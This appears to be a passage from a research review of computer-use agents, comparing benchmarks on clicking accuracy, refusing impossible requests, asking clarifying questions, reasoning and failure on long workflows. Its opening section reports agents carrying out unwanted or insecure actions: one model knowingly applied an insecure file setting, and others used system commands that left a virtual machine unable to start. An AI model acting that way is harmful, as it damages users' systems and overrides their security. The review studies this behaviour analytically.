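| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 50.0 | 96.6 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0 | 56.6 | 96.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 76.6 | 16.6 | 93.3 | 10.0 |

Across all 90 tasks, agents intended to take the unwanted action in 80.8% of cases on average, ranging from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. They carried it out in 41.3% of cases. Llama's low completion rates reflect weak computer skills rather than caution.

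These rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, some agents did damage even when they failed at the task. They couldn't create the huge partition through the graphical interface, so they tried system commands instead, and sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start.

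Agents sometimes recognised a problem and continued anyway. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that opening the files to everyone was insecure and suggested a safer setting, then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the partition wouldn't fit on the disk but continued because the user had requested it.

### Why agents rarely ask or stop

One likely cause is training that rewards only completed tasks. Suppose a completed task earns one point, anything else earns nothing, and nobody is there to answer questions. A guess that is right 40% of the time earns 0.4 points on average, while stopping to ask earns none, so training favours guessing even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

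Demonstrations may teach the same habit. Many recordings show people carrying out a complete written instruction, so they rarely show anyone asking a question or declining. Grounding exercises also usually have a correct place to click, except in refusal grounding, which checks whether a model declines when the target element is absent.

Most computer-use benchmarks don't reward asking for clarification either, because their instructions already contain every detail, though OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user whom the agent can question. Some scoring rules even penalise appropriate caution. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model played 44 people and reworded 74 web tasks as each person might. In one case, an older user wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent a job offer. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending it, and the simulated user gave it five out of five,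 but the original checker recorded a failure. Such requested stops account for 11.2% of the cases in which rewording lowered a model's score.

None of these studies varied the training to test these explanations. But the effect of prompts suggests that agents can often notice a problem but don't do so by default. When Shayegani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider safety and feasibility and reflect before each step, its rate of blind intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. Most other models improved less. Training for computer use doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. The three models with the lowest rates had all received it, although their makers probably also trained them for safety.

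### When a question is worth asking

An agent needs to ask enough questions to be reliable, but not so many that it becomes tiresome. Designers faced this problem long before language models. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) cites a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz that listed "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the faults of early software agents.

Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, C the cost of a wrong guess and Q the cost of a question. Guessing costs (1 − p)C on average. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better when

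(1 − p)C > Q.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that four people are coming to the birthday dinner. A wrong booking takes ten minutes to fix, and answering a question takes one. Guessing loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If it is equally sure of the title of a calendar entry, which takes a minute to correct, guessing loses only 0.2 minutes on average and the agent should go ahead. If a mistake would be as bad as losing 300 minutes, such as one that forfeits a large deposit, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.7% sure.

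A question saves time only if it is about the missing detail. If the probability of that is h, the average saving is h(1 − p)C. Li and colleagues found that only 24% of agents' questions were about something the user had left out. With h = 0.24, a question about the dinner saves 0.48 minutes on average but takes one minute. *π-Bench* (2026) also lists untargeted questions among the common failures of personal assistants.

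This helps explain why forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task didn't help in PersonaCUABench. It met 42.1% of the requirements on the reworded requests, down from 43.4%. Better questions wouldn't have fixed most of the errors either. Across all nine models, only 17.1% of the cases with a lower score lost points solely because the user hadn't mentioned something. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said and still got a requirement wrong.

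A more selective prompt worked better in iPrefBench. Before starting, the agent had to read the history and ask about anything it couldn't resolve. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8% and its recall from 25.7% to 85.0%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Over the 130 tasks, that works out to about 226 requests instead of 48, and 19 more completed tasks, or one for roughly every nine extra requests. If each request takes the user a minute, the extra questions save time overall when a failed task would lose the user more than about nine minutes.

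An agent can also make wrong guesses less harmful. It can fill in the booking form for four people and show it to the user before pressing Confirm. The user can then quickly check the date, restaurant and number of guests, including any detail the agent guessed without realising it.

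## General vision-language models compared with GUI-specialised models

An agent's developer can choose a general VLM or one with further training on screens. In mid-2025 the specialised model seemed the easy choice, because many general models could hardly click. General models have since caught up on clicking, and researchers have begun to ask what models lose through the extra training.

### Clicking in mid-2025

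*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of model on six platforms, including Windows and Android. The benchmark has four levels: multiple-choice questions about screenshots, grounding, tasks in one application and tasks across several. Half of the 3,574 grounding instructions describe an element's appearance and rough position, and the other half describe what it does. The table gives percentage scores for the hardest questions and for grounding.

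| Model | Kind | Questions about screens | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 53.5 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 35.7 | 4.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 64.6 | 41.83 |
| InternVL3-72B | General | 75.7 | 72.20 |
| UGround-V1-7B | Specialised | Not tested | 65.68 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Specialised | 35.8 | 74.25 |

GPT-4o answered many of the questions about a screen correctly, but its clicks almost always missed the target, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO clicked accurately but answered poorly. In Wang and colleagues' own table, the general model InternVL3-72B came within about two points of the best specialised model at locating elements, which contradicts their conclusion that general models inherently lack the ability to do this accurately.

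Claude's score is also suspiciously low for a model that Anthropic had trained to place a cursor, and may reflect an error in converting coordinates.

### Pairing a planner with a locator

Some agents combine the two kinds of model. The general model, or planner, describes the next step, such as "click the Export button in the top toolbar", and the specialised model, or locator, turns that description into coordinates.

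Wang and colleagues compared such pairs with single models, allowing 50 steps per task. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Agent | One application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 9.35 | 3.68 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 23.02 | 6.00 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO alone | 25.33 | 7.96 |
| GPT-4o with UGround-V1-7B | 25.07 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.60 | 8.78 |

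Adding UI-TARS-1.5-7B as a locator nearly tripled GPT-4o's success in single applications, while adding GPT-4o as a planner to UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained only 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues therefore call grounding the main bottleneck, but the two models did not have equal room to improve. GPT-4o clicked so poorly that almost any locator would have helped, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B could already plan to some extent. Starting with a model that clicked well but could not plan would have made planning look like the bottleneck.

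The average gain was small, but the effect varied widely between platforms. With GPT-4o as planner, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on Windows, Android and the web, but fell from 29.8% to 22.9% on Linux. The Linux tasks come from OSWorld, and UI-TARS may have learned to plan that kind of task better than GPT-4o could.

The best pair's lead on tasks across several applications comes mostly from how 47 web tasks were scored, rather than from better planning. The researchers didn't run the UI-TARS models on those tasks because the models had no action for switching browser tabs, but the published averages count the tasks as failures. On the other 201 tasks, UI-TARS-72B-DPO alone and the best pair both completed about 10%.

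Once locators work reasonably well, the choice of planner matters more. In the JARVISGUI tests described earlier, a better planner raised success on short tasks by about six points. That is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of four locators.

Using separate models as planner and locator creates a weakness that a single model avoids, because the locator receives only a description of the target, not the reason for the click. If the planner describes a button that isn't there, the locator has to detect and report the error, or the agent will click something else.

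### Six kinds of grounding

By December 2025, the gap in clicking between general and GUI-specialised models had narrowed. *VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) divides grounding into six tasks, with 6,166 instructions for 97 phone, web and desktop applications. The Ant Group team that built it also makes the UI-Venus models.

Three of the tasks are basic. The model finds an element from its type or text ("Find the 'Image' menu item"), its appearance ("the icon shaped like a red flame") or its position. The other three are advanced:

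- **Reasoning:** the model works out the target from information on the screen, such as which ticket has the third-highest price and the latest departure.
- **Function:** the instruction gives only the purpose, such as turning on the device's GPS.
- **Refusal:** the element doesn't exist, and the model has to decline (refusal grounding).

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the English instructions. The first six models are general and the last five are specialised.

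| Model | Type or text | Appearance | Position | Reasoning | Function | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 37.8 | 14.6 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.1 | 61.3 | 53.1 | 14.7 | 32.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 24.8 | 47.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 76.2 | 86.5 | 77.5 | 30.2 | 61.9 | 25.6 |
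| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.8 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 50.1 | 78.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 56.6 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 0.2 |
| GUI-G²-7B | 68.1 | 80.3 | 71.3 | 23.5 | 51.4 | 0.0 |
| GTA1-32B | 75.4 | 88.1 | 76.8 | 38.8 | 67.1 | 0.0 |
| Holo1.5-72B | 81.8 | 92.0 | 84.8 | 40.4 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 51.3 |

On the basic tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 77.0%, ahead of every specialised model of similar size. At around 30 billion parameters, general and specialised models were level at about 79%. Among the largest models, the specialised Holo1.5-72B scored nine points higher than the general Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but Qwen2.5-VL is an older generation than Qwen3-VL, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test a Qwen3-VL model of that size.

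Specialised models kept a clearer lead on reasoning and function. GTA1-32B beat Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B by nine points on reasoning and five on function, although the two tied on the basic tasks. Training on screens may teach a model what common controls do, which it doesn't need to know when a control is described by its appearance.

The researchers chose the items by running five models on a larger collection, removing most items that all five got right, and then favouring those that few got right. This lowered the five models' scores relative to models not used in the selection. Four of the five were specialised models with about seven billion parameters, and the other was Qwen3-VL-8B, so the selection is unlikely to explain Qwen3-VL-8B's lead over small specialised models. However, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote most of the basic and functional instructions, which may have made them easier for related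 models.

Labelling errors also make small differences between models hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues had annotators check 500 items from each of several benchmarks without knowing which benchmark an item came from. The annotators found faults in 10.8% of ScreenSpot-V2 items and 10.4% of UI-Vision items, compared with 2.6% of items in Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark. Most of the faults were badly drawn rectangles around the target, which could cause a correct click to be marked wrong or an incorrect click to be marked right.

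The leading general models have since become much better at clicking, and GPT-6 Astra now scores well above the specialised Qwen-UI-Agent on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Declining an impossible request

To create the refusal items, Zhou and colleagues changed one detail of a valid instruction, such as asking for an icon in the upper right corner when it was in the upper left. Their prompt allowed a model to answer [-1, -1] if the request was impossible. Thirteen of the 18 specialised models never refused correctly in 900 attempts. The best specialised model, UI-Venus-Ground-72B, refused correctly 51.33% of the time, well below the general model Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 78.11%.

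The best evidence that specialised training caused the loss of correct refusals comes from two models that began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After this training, GUI-G²-7B's correct refusals fell from 18% to zero, while every other score in the table rose by between 9 and 19 points. UI-TARS-1.5-7B also lost nearly all its refusals.

A score of exactly zero suggests that these models don't use the refusal option at all, since a model that used it inaccurately would still get some requests right. If every training example has a target to click, the model never learns to give any other kind of answer. Zhou and colleagues call this overfitting and suggest adding pairs of correct and incorrect instructions to the training data, which seems a plausible remedy because the gap is so specific.

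A high refusal score doesn't prove that a model can tell which requests to refuse, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. GPT-4o refused correctly in 43% of cases but found only 4.5% of elements from their type or text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's result is more convincing because it also got 76% of the basic items right, so it can't have refused most valid requests. Refusal scores vary a lot among general models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64%, but the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored only 26%.

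Refusing isn't always the most helpful response. If a user asks for "the text at 2:35 PM in the upper right corner" and that text is in the upper left, a person might assume the user had mixed up the corners and click it. VenusBench-GD counts that click as wrong, along with clicks on an unrelated element in the upper right, which would be more harmful in real use.

### Answering questions and carrying out tasks

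Other abilities show a different pattern. *GUI-CEval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 201 Chinese phone apps, using multiple-choice questions and tasks to carry out. Perception questions cover the elements and text on a screen, and planning questions cover the next step towards a goal. Reflection questions are about whether an action was right or which step in a recording was a mistake. Evaluation questions include whether a task is complete. The table shows percentage scores for two general Qwen models and three versions of UI-TARS.

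| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-7B-SFT | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | UI-TARS-72B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception questions | 75.3 | 58.9 | 3.8 | 82.3 | 70.3 |
| Planning questions | 54.8 | 35.0 | 1.9 | 66.7 | 45.5 |
| Reflection questions | 14.3 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 21.0 | 11.0 |
| Evaluation questions | 34.0 | 29.0 | 12.6 | 40.1 | 41.1 |
| Grounding | 89.4 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
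| Next action in a recorded task | 54.2 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 79.4 |
| Tasks completed on a real phone | 9.2 | 29.6 | 28.3 | 26.9 | 33.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B beat UI-TARS-72B-SFT by 21 points on planning questions, but UI-TARS completed more tasks. One explanation is that specialised training teaches a model to take the right next step without making it better at explaining or judging a plan.

Another explanation is that the training damages a model's ability to answer questions in the required form. UI-TARS-7B-DPO got 3.8% of perception questions right. Many of these questions have four options, so random guessing would have scored far higher. Yet the model completed 28.3% of the real phone tasks, which it could hardly have done if it couldn't understand screens or plan. The low score is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge of screens.

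For the smaller models, the lead in completing tasks is also less certain than it looks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed 27.7% of the phone tasks, three times as many as the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Something unrelated to general ability, such as the format of its actions, may have lowered the 7B model's score. The UI-TARS models in the table started from Qwen2-VL rather than Qwen2.5-VL, so the table doesn't compare the same model before and after GUI training.

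Both kinds of model were sensitive to the starting screen. Li and colleagues usually started each task on the phone's home screen. When they started it inside an unrelated car app, UI-TARS-7B-SFT's success rate fell from 29.6% to 21.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fell to zero. Even starting on the home page of the right app reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's success rate from 27.7% to 12.5%, although this removed a step. The model may have learned to start by opening an app and failed to adapt when the app was already open.

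### Hiding the button

An agent that has seen many phone screens may learn that the confirm button is usually at the bottom right and click there without looking for it. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by changing screens and checking whether agents behaved differently.

Three tests used steps that an agent had got right. One covered the target with a 50-pixel black block and asked the agent to act again. Another erased the target and filled the gap with colours from the surrounding pixels. A third cut the screenshot into quarters and enlarged the one containing the target. In that third test, the target was still visible but had moved, so an agent that located it from the screenshot should have clicked in the new place.

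The table gives results for six agents, in percentages. The first column of figures shows how often the agent clicked within 50 pixels of its original click after the researchers covered the target. The next shows how often it did something else that could make sense, such as waiting or going back. The last shows how often it still acted correctly on the enlarged quarter.

| Agent | Same click, target covered | Waited, went back or stopped | Correct on enlarged quarter |
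|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 53.0 |
| OS-Genesis-8B | 98.8 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 69.7 | 5.5 | 63.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.6 | 4.0 | 43.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 49.0 | 13.7 | 61.1 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 46.0 | 18.2 | 57.1 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agents rely more on memorised positions than on reasoning. The evidence is strongest for OS-Genesis-8B. On the enlarged quarter of the screen, 95.6% of its clicks stayed within 50 pixels of where they had been on the full screen, even though the target had moved. However, the model would also click in the same places if it received element positions as text along with the picture, because changing the picture would not change the text.

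For the other agents, clicking a covered target is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a person can also tell where the 5 is on a number pad when a black square covers it. A 50-pixel block may also leave much of a wide button visible. Aguvis clicked in the same place almost every time when the target was covered, but it succeeded on about half of the enlarged quarters, so it was not just repeating fixed coordinates.

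On steps that called for opening an app or typing text, the researchers also replaced the instruction with "Click the Amazon APP". GUI-Owl-7B then gave the original answer only 2.3% of the time, while Aguvis still gave it 93.4% of the time. Cheng and colleagues interpret Aguvis's result as reliance on what is on the screen. But the correct text it typed must have come from somewhere, perhaps the overall goal. Ignoring an instruction that makes no sense for the task could show good judgement.

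The study tested only specialised agents, 18 in all, so it can't show that specialised training caused the behaviour. General models also rely on familiar positions. When Jahin and Parvez swapped in the wrong screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still found about two-thirds as many targets as before.

### Teaching a specialised model something new

If specialised training makes a model rigid, it should also make further learning harder. An experiment in *GUI-CIDER* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) seems to show this.

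They began with recordings of phone tasks and had a strong language model turn them into text. For each step, the text describes the screens before and after, the action, the reason for it and how the interface produced the result. It also includes a plan for the whole task. A program then filtered the texts, keeping each one with probability

g = b + λf(1 − b), where b = 1 / (1 + αd).

Here f rises with the number of words such as "because" and "unless", d is meant to measure how many similar texts there are, and α and λ set the strength of the two effects. With α = 4, λ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, a text with no causal words has a 33% chance of being kept, compared with 67% for a text full of them. But as published, d increases with a text's distance from its neighbours, so either the formula contains an error or the filter removes unusual texts rather than repetitive ones.

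Finally, the researchers trained two models to predict the next word of the remaining texts, without pictures. One was a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the other was OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, which had already been trained extensively on computer use. They added the texts in steps of 20% and measured how often each model chose the right action on AITZ, a collection of recorded phone tasks. As the amount of text grew, the general model improved, while OS-Atlas got steadily worse.

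Wu and colleagues think the earlier training had damaged OS-Atlas's general language ability, and they recommend teaching a model about interfaces before training it to act. The recommendation may be right, but the experiment supports it only weakly because it compares one model of each kind on one collection. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B was also built from Qwen2-VL-7B, which is older than Qwen3-VL-8B. Giving the same texts to the original Qwen2-VL-7B would have separated the effects of specialisation and age. Plain text might also have disrupted OS-Atlas's tendency to answer with actions without affecting its ability to learn.

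The general model also gained little, with its accuracy on AITZ rising from 40.8% to 42.1%. A related result suggests this kind of training can harm a general model too. On another collection, GUI-Odyssey, unfiltered texts lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 44.2% to 42.3%, while filtered texts raised it to 48.6%.

Ordinary training on recorded actions helped far more. These are Qwen3-VL-8B's percentages of correct actions:

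| Training | AITZ | AndroidControl | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 52.5 | 44.2 |
| Texts about interfaces | 42.1 | 54.1 | 48.6 |
| Recorded actions | 58.2 | 65.3 | 71.7 |
| Texts, then recorded actions | 60.3 | 66.8 | 73.4 |

Specialised training therefore improves performance on tasks like those in the recordings, and the texts add about two points. Wu and colleagues also emphasise that their model nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on GUI Knowledge Bench (66.51% against 66.53%), but Qwen3-VL-8B already scored 65.23% before the training.

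Their model also scored 94.7% on the easy screen questions from MMBench-GUI, compared with the 79.2% that Wang and colleagues reported for InternVL3-72B. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the original scoring rule reduces the credit for each correct answer according to the number of options, so even a perfect score would be at most 83.3%.

Results on GUI Knowledge Bench fit better with the idea that specialisation makes a model worse at some tasks. GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B both began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When asked which screen would follow an action, the original model was right 52% of the time, while the specialised models were each right 22% of the time. Trouble with the answer format could explain part of the drop, as with UI-TARS's poor results on GUI-CEval.

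### Does longer reasoning help?

Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?*, compared how six models performed on phone tasks with and without writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On ScreenSpot, a grounding test, reasoning usually made clicking less accurate, by as much as 29.7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 8.6 points when it gave the centre of the target but lost 16.1 when it had to give a rectangle. On recorded AndroidControl tasks, the average gain was less than one point.

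Results on AndroidWorld, where agents carry out complete tasks, depended on the model. The table shows, for three agent programs, how many percentage points reasoning added to the share of tasks completed.

| Model | M3A, numbered labels | M3A, accessibility tree | T3A, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +9.5 | +5.2 | +4.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | +3.5 | +2.6 | +7.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.5 | −2.7 | −3.5 |
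| Qwen3-VL-8B | −5.2 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −22.4 | −12.0 | −8.6 |

Claude's largest gain came almost entirely from easy tasks, where its success rate rose from 40% to 56%. Its success rate on hard tasks stayed at 16%. Qwen3-VL-4B often got stuck repeating the same reasoning.

Many individual answers can also change even when the average changes little. Of the ScreenSpot items that Gemini got right without reasoning, it got 36% wrong with reasoning when using one answer format. It also solved some items with reasoning that it had failed without it. Zhang and colleagues found cases where the reasoning described the screen incorrectly, and others where the final action didn't match the reasoning.

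Reasoning seems to help more on tasks that leave more to work out. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason at length. The reasoning version was slightly worse on basic grounding tasks but scored 22.8 points higher on reasoning tasks and 12.2 points higher on function tasks. That would put it at about 48% on reasoning tasks, level with the much larger UI-Venus-Ground-72B. The specialised models' lead on such tasks may therefore be partly due to general models being tested without reasoning.

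Reasoning also makes agents slower and more expensive to run. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models wrote 3 to 15 times as many tokens when they reasoned. An agent could avoid much of this by reasoning only when the target isn't obvious, such as when it has to compare prices.

Recorded tests may understate the benefit because they often accept only one action at each step. To search for a flight, for instance, a user can press the search button or type a destination into the search bar. A model that reasons its way to a sensible but less common action would fail a test that accepts only the usual one. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) annotated every reasonable action in 508 phone tasks and found an average of 2.95 per step. Accepting all of them raised agents' scores by up to 16 points.

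MobiBench also shows how much a comparison of models depends on the software around them. Im and colleagues divide an agent into the model and four other parts, which describe the screen, build the prompt, record the history and check proposed actions. Changing only those four parts moved one model's success rate from 4.72% to 42.72%. That range is wider than most gaps between general and specialised models, so a fair comparison has to test each model with software that suits it.

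## How much of task failure these errors explain

An agent can do badly on a test of spatial relations and still file an expense claim correctly, because it may not need those relations or may recover from a wrong click. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 31% of GUI-PRIMITIVES items right, yet it belongs to a group of models that complete about 80% of the original OSWorld tasks. To find out how much weak screen understanding matters in practice, researchers have to examine why agents fail tasks.

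### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and it never repairs a mistake, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Tasks in the original OSWorld average about 30 steps, and an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 74% of tasks that long. Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps on the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0, and at 99% per step an agent would complete only 4% of tasks that long. To complete half of them, it would need to get 99.8% of steps right.

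Real agents repair some of their mistakes, which can matter as much as accuracy. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but undoes nine errors in ten, its success rate over 318 steps rises from 4% to 73%. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, recovery and repair take up less than 7% of agents' activity. This could mean that agents overlook most of their errors, or that repairs are quick.

Errors aren't independent, because they cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose the risk of an error is 0.2% per step in half the tasks and 1.8% in the other half. The average is 1%, but the agent completes 53% of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, or 27% overall.

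Some actions are also far less likely than others to make a task fail. OSWorld 2.0 tested Claude Opus 4.8 with one action per turn and with several. With one, it made about 190 tool calls per task (requests to click, type, run a command and so on) and completed 18.5% of the workflows. With several, it made about 482 calls per task and completed 20.6%. If every call carried the same risk of failure, the extra calls would have cut its success rate to about 1%.

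Even a correct estimate of the risk per step wouldn't show what kinds of errors the agent made, because missed clicks, forgotten prices and bad plans all reduce p, the chance that a step succeeds, in the same way.

### What remains on short tasks

XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, released a revised version in July 2025 and announced it in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*. The lab runs the agents itself under the same settings, according to its *OSWorld* page, and lets developers leave out eight of the 369 tasks because those eight need manual configuration.

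In August 2026, the best agent in Yutori's copy of the OSWorld results completed 90.2% of the tasks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well models follow changes on a desktop, gives 72.36% for people and 12.24% for the best model when OSWorld first appeared. The human figure comes from the original version of OSWorld, so its comparison with the 90.2% is rough.

A score of 90.2% on 361 short desktop tasks means about 35 failures, so misreading the screen now causes the best agents to fail at most a tenth of these tasks. Agents fail much more often on long workflows, so misreading could account for more failures there.

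### Ten difficulties in long workflows

The 108 workflows in OSWorld 2.0 use 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, along with ordinary desktop programs. New messages can arrive while the agent is working. The researchers tagged each workflow with one or more of ten difficulties:

| Difficulty | What the agent has to do | Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | Match facts from several documents or programs | 46 |
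| Visual-spatial precision | Get a layout or shape exactly right | 45 |
| Implicit-state inference | Recover facts that the instruction leaves out | 43 |
| Multi-item state tracking | Keep track of a large set of items | 43 |
| Conflict disambiguation | Choose between outdated or contradictory information | 39 |
| Multimodal editing | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 |
| Tutorial following | Learn a procedure from a guide | 22 |
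| Dynamic environment | Respond to news that changes the task | 10 |
| Streaming interaction | Act on a screen that keeps changing | 6 |
| Proactive interaction | Ask the user for something | 6 |

Most workflows have more than one difficulty, so a low score on workflows with a certain tag doesn't prove that the tagged difficulty caused the failures. The researchers examined attempts by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and labelled each difficulty as handled, blocked or untested. "Blocked" means that the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it. "Untested" means that the agent never reached it, failed for another reason or took a shortcut around it.

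They conclude that all three models are weak at recovering hidden state, tracking many items, resolving conflicts and responding to changes. In one workflow, the agent has to approve purchases according to rules in a team chat. Partway through, one message replaces a rule, and a later one revises the limits on spending and suppliers. Agents could read these messages but often carried on with the old plan.

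The two stronger models had different weaknesses. These are their average partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint an agent passes, in percent:

| Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-spatial precision | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| Multimodal editing | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Proactive interaction | 43.1 | 52.0 |

Opus leads by 8.9 points on asking the user, but that category has only six workflows, so the gap equals about half the credit for one workflow. GPT-5.5's lead on visual-spatial work is more reliable because it equals full credit for about three of 45 workflows.

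The cases the researchers describe support their view that basic interface control isn't the main problem, but the scores don't rule out trouble with visual work. On dynamic environments, one of the four supposed weak points, both models scored about 45 or 46%. Opus scored lower than that on visual-spatial precision and multimodal editing. In one workflow, agents read the dimensions on an engineering drawing and built a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry. In another, a pop-up kept moving, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

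Agents also struggled with some workflows that people find easy. Of the workflows that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 0.7) and 44% were hard (below 0.3). The researchers attribute this mainly to the need for good timing and checking visual results.

How many task failures come from poor screen understanding depends on what the term includes. If it means only finding and clicking the right element, mistakes in it explain few of the failures described in OSWorld 2.0. If it also includes connecting information from several screens and noticing that a screen has changed, it overlaps with most of the difficulties that blocked the agents.

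### Whole workflows and partial credit

The benchmark tracker Steel.dev reports that Sai, an agent from the company Simular, completed 28.25% of the workflows, compared with 20.6% for the best agent in June 2026. The higher reported scores of 73% for Sai and about 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol count partial credit, so comparing them with the 20.6% would overstate progress. Steel.dev attributes the Sai score to Simular, which helped create the benchmark, and the GPT-5.6 Sol score to OpenAI's launch announcement.

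Snorkel AI, another partner in the benchmark, publishes both kinds of score in its leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0*. The table combines Snorkel's figures from early December 2026 with those for Sai. The last column gives each agent's average credit on the workflows it didn't complete, calculated as (s − c) / (1 − c), where c is the share of workflows it completed and s is its average partial score. All figures are percentages.

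| System | Workflows completed | Partial score | Average credit on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, best run | 44.3 | 77.7 | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5, another run | 31.4 | 68.3 | 54 |
| Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Both runs of Opus 5 used maximum reasoning effort and batched actions, yet their completion rates differ by 13 points. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark have different tasks and grading, which might account for some of the gap. Meta reports 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, seven points below Snorkel's figure. The leaderboard has no results for the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

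Opus 5 earned, on average, more than half the available credit even in the workflows it didn't complete. An agent that couldn't find and press buttons would struggle to do that, though some of those workflows may still have gone wrong from the start. Trackers emphasise different scores. Epoch AI charts completed workflows, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because that score separates them better.

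### Following an agent step by step

An agent that goes wrong at the first click can get the same final score as one that forgets to save at the end. To examine the steps in between, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. They chose tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then marked which subgoal each step aimed at and whether the step made progress.

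The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model achieved every feasible subgoal, followed by the percentage of its clicks, drags and keyboard actions that made progress.

| Model | Tasks completed | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1 | 72.4 | 53.9 | 76.6 |
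| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1 | 82.7 | 51.6 | 79.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 |

MiniMax M3 seems to have trouble with the pointer, since its keyboard actions usually made progress but its clicks usually didn't. Wang and colleagues found that it often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window, which Claude and GPT-5.6 rarely did. Kimi K3 did poorly with both the pointer and the keyboard, so bad aim alone is less likely to explain its results.

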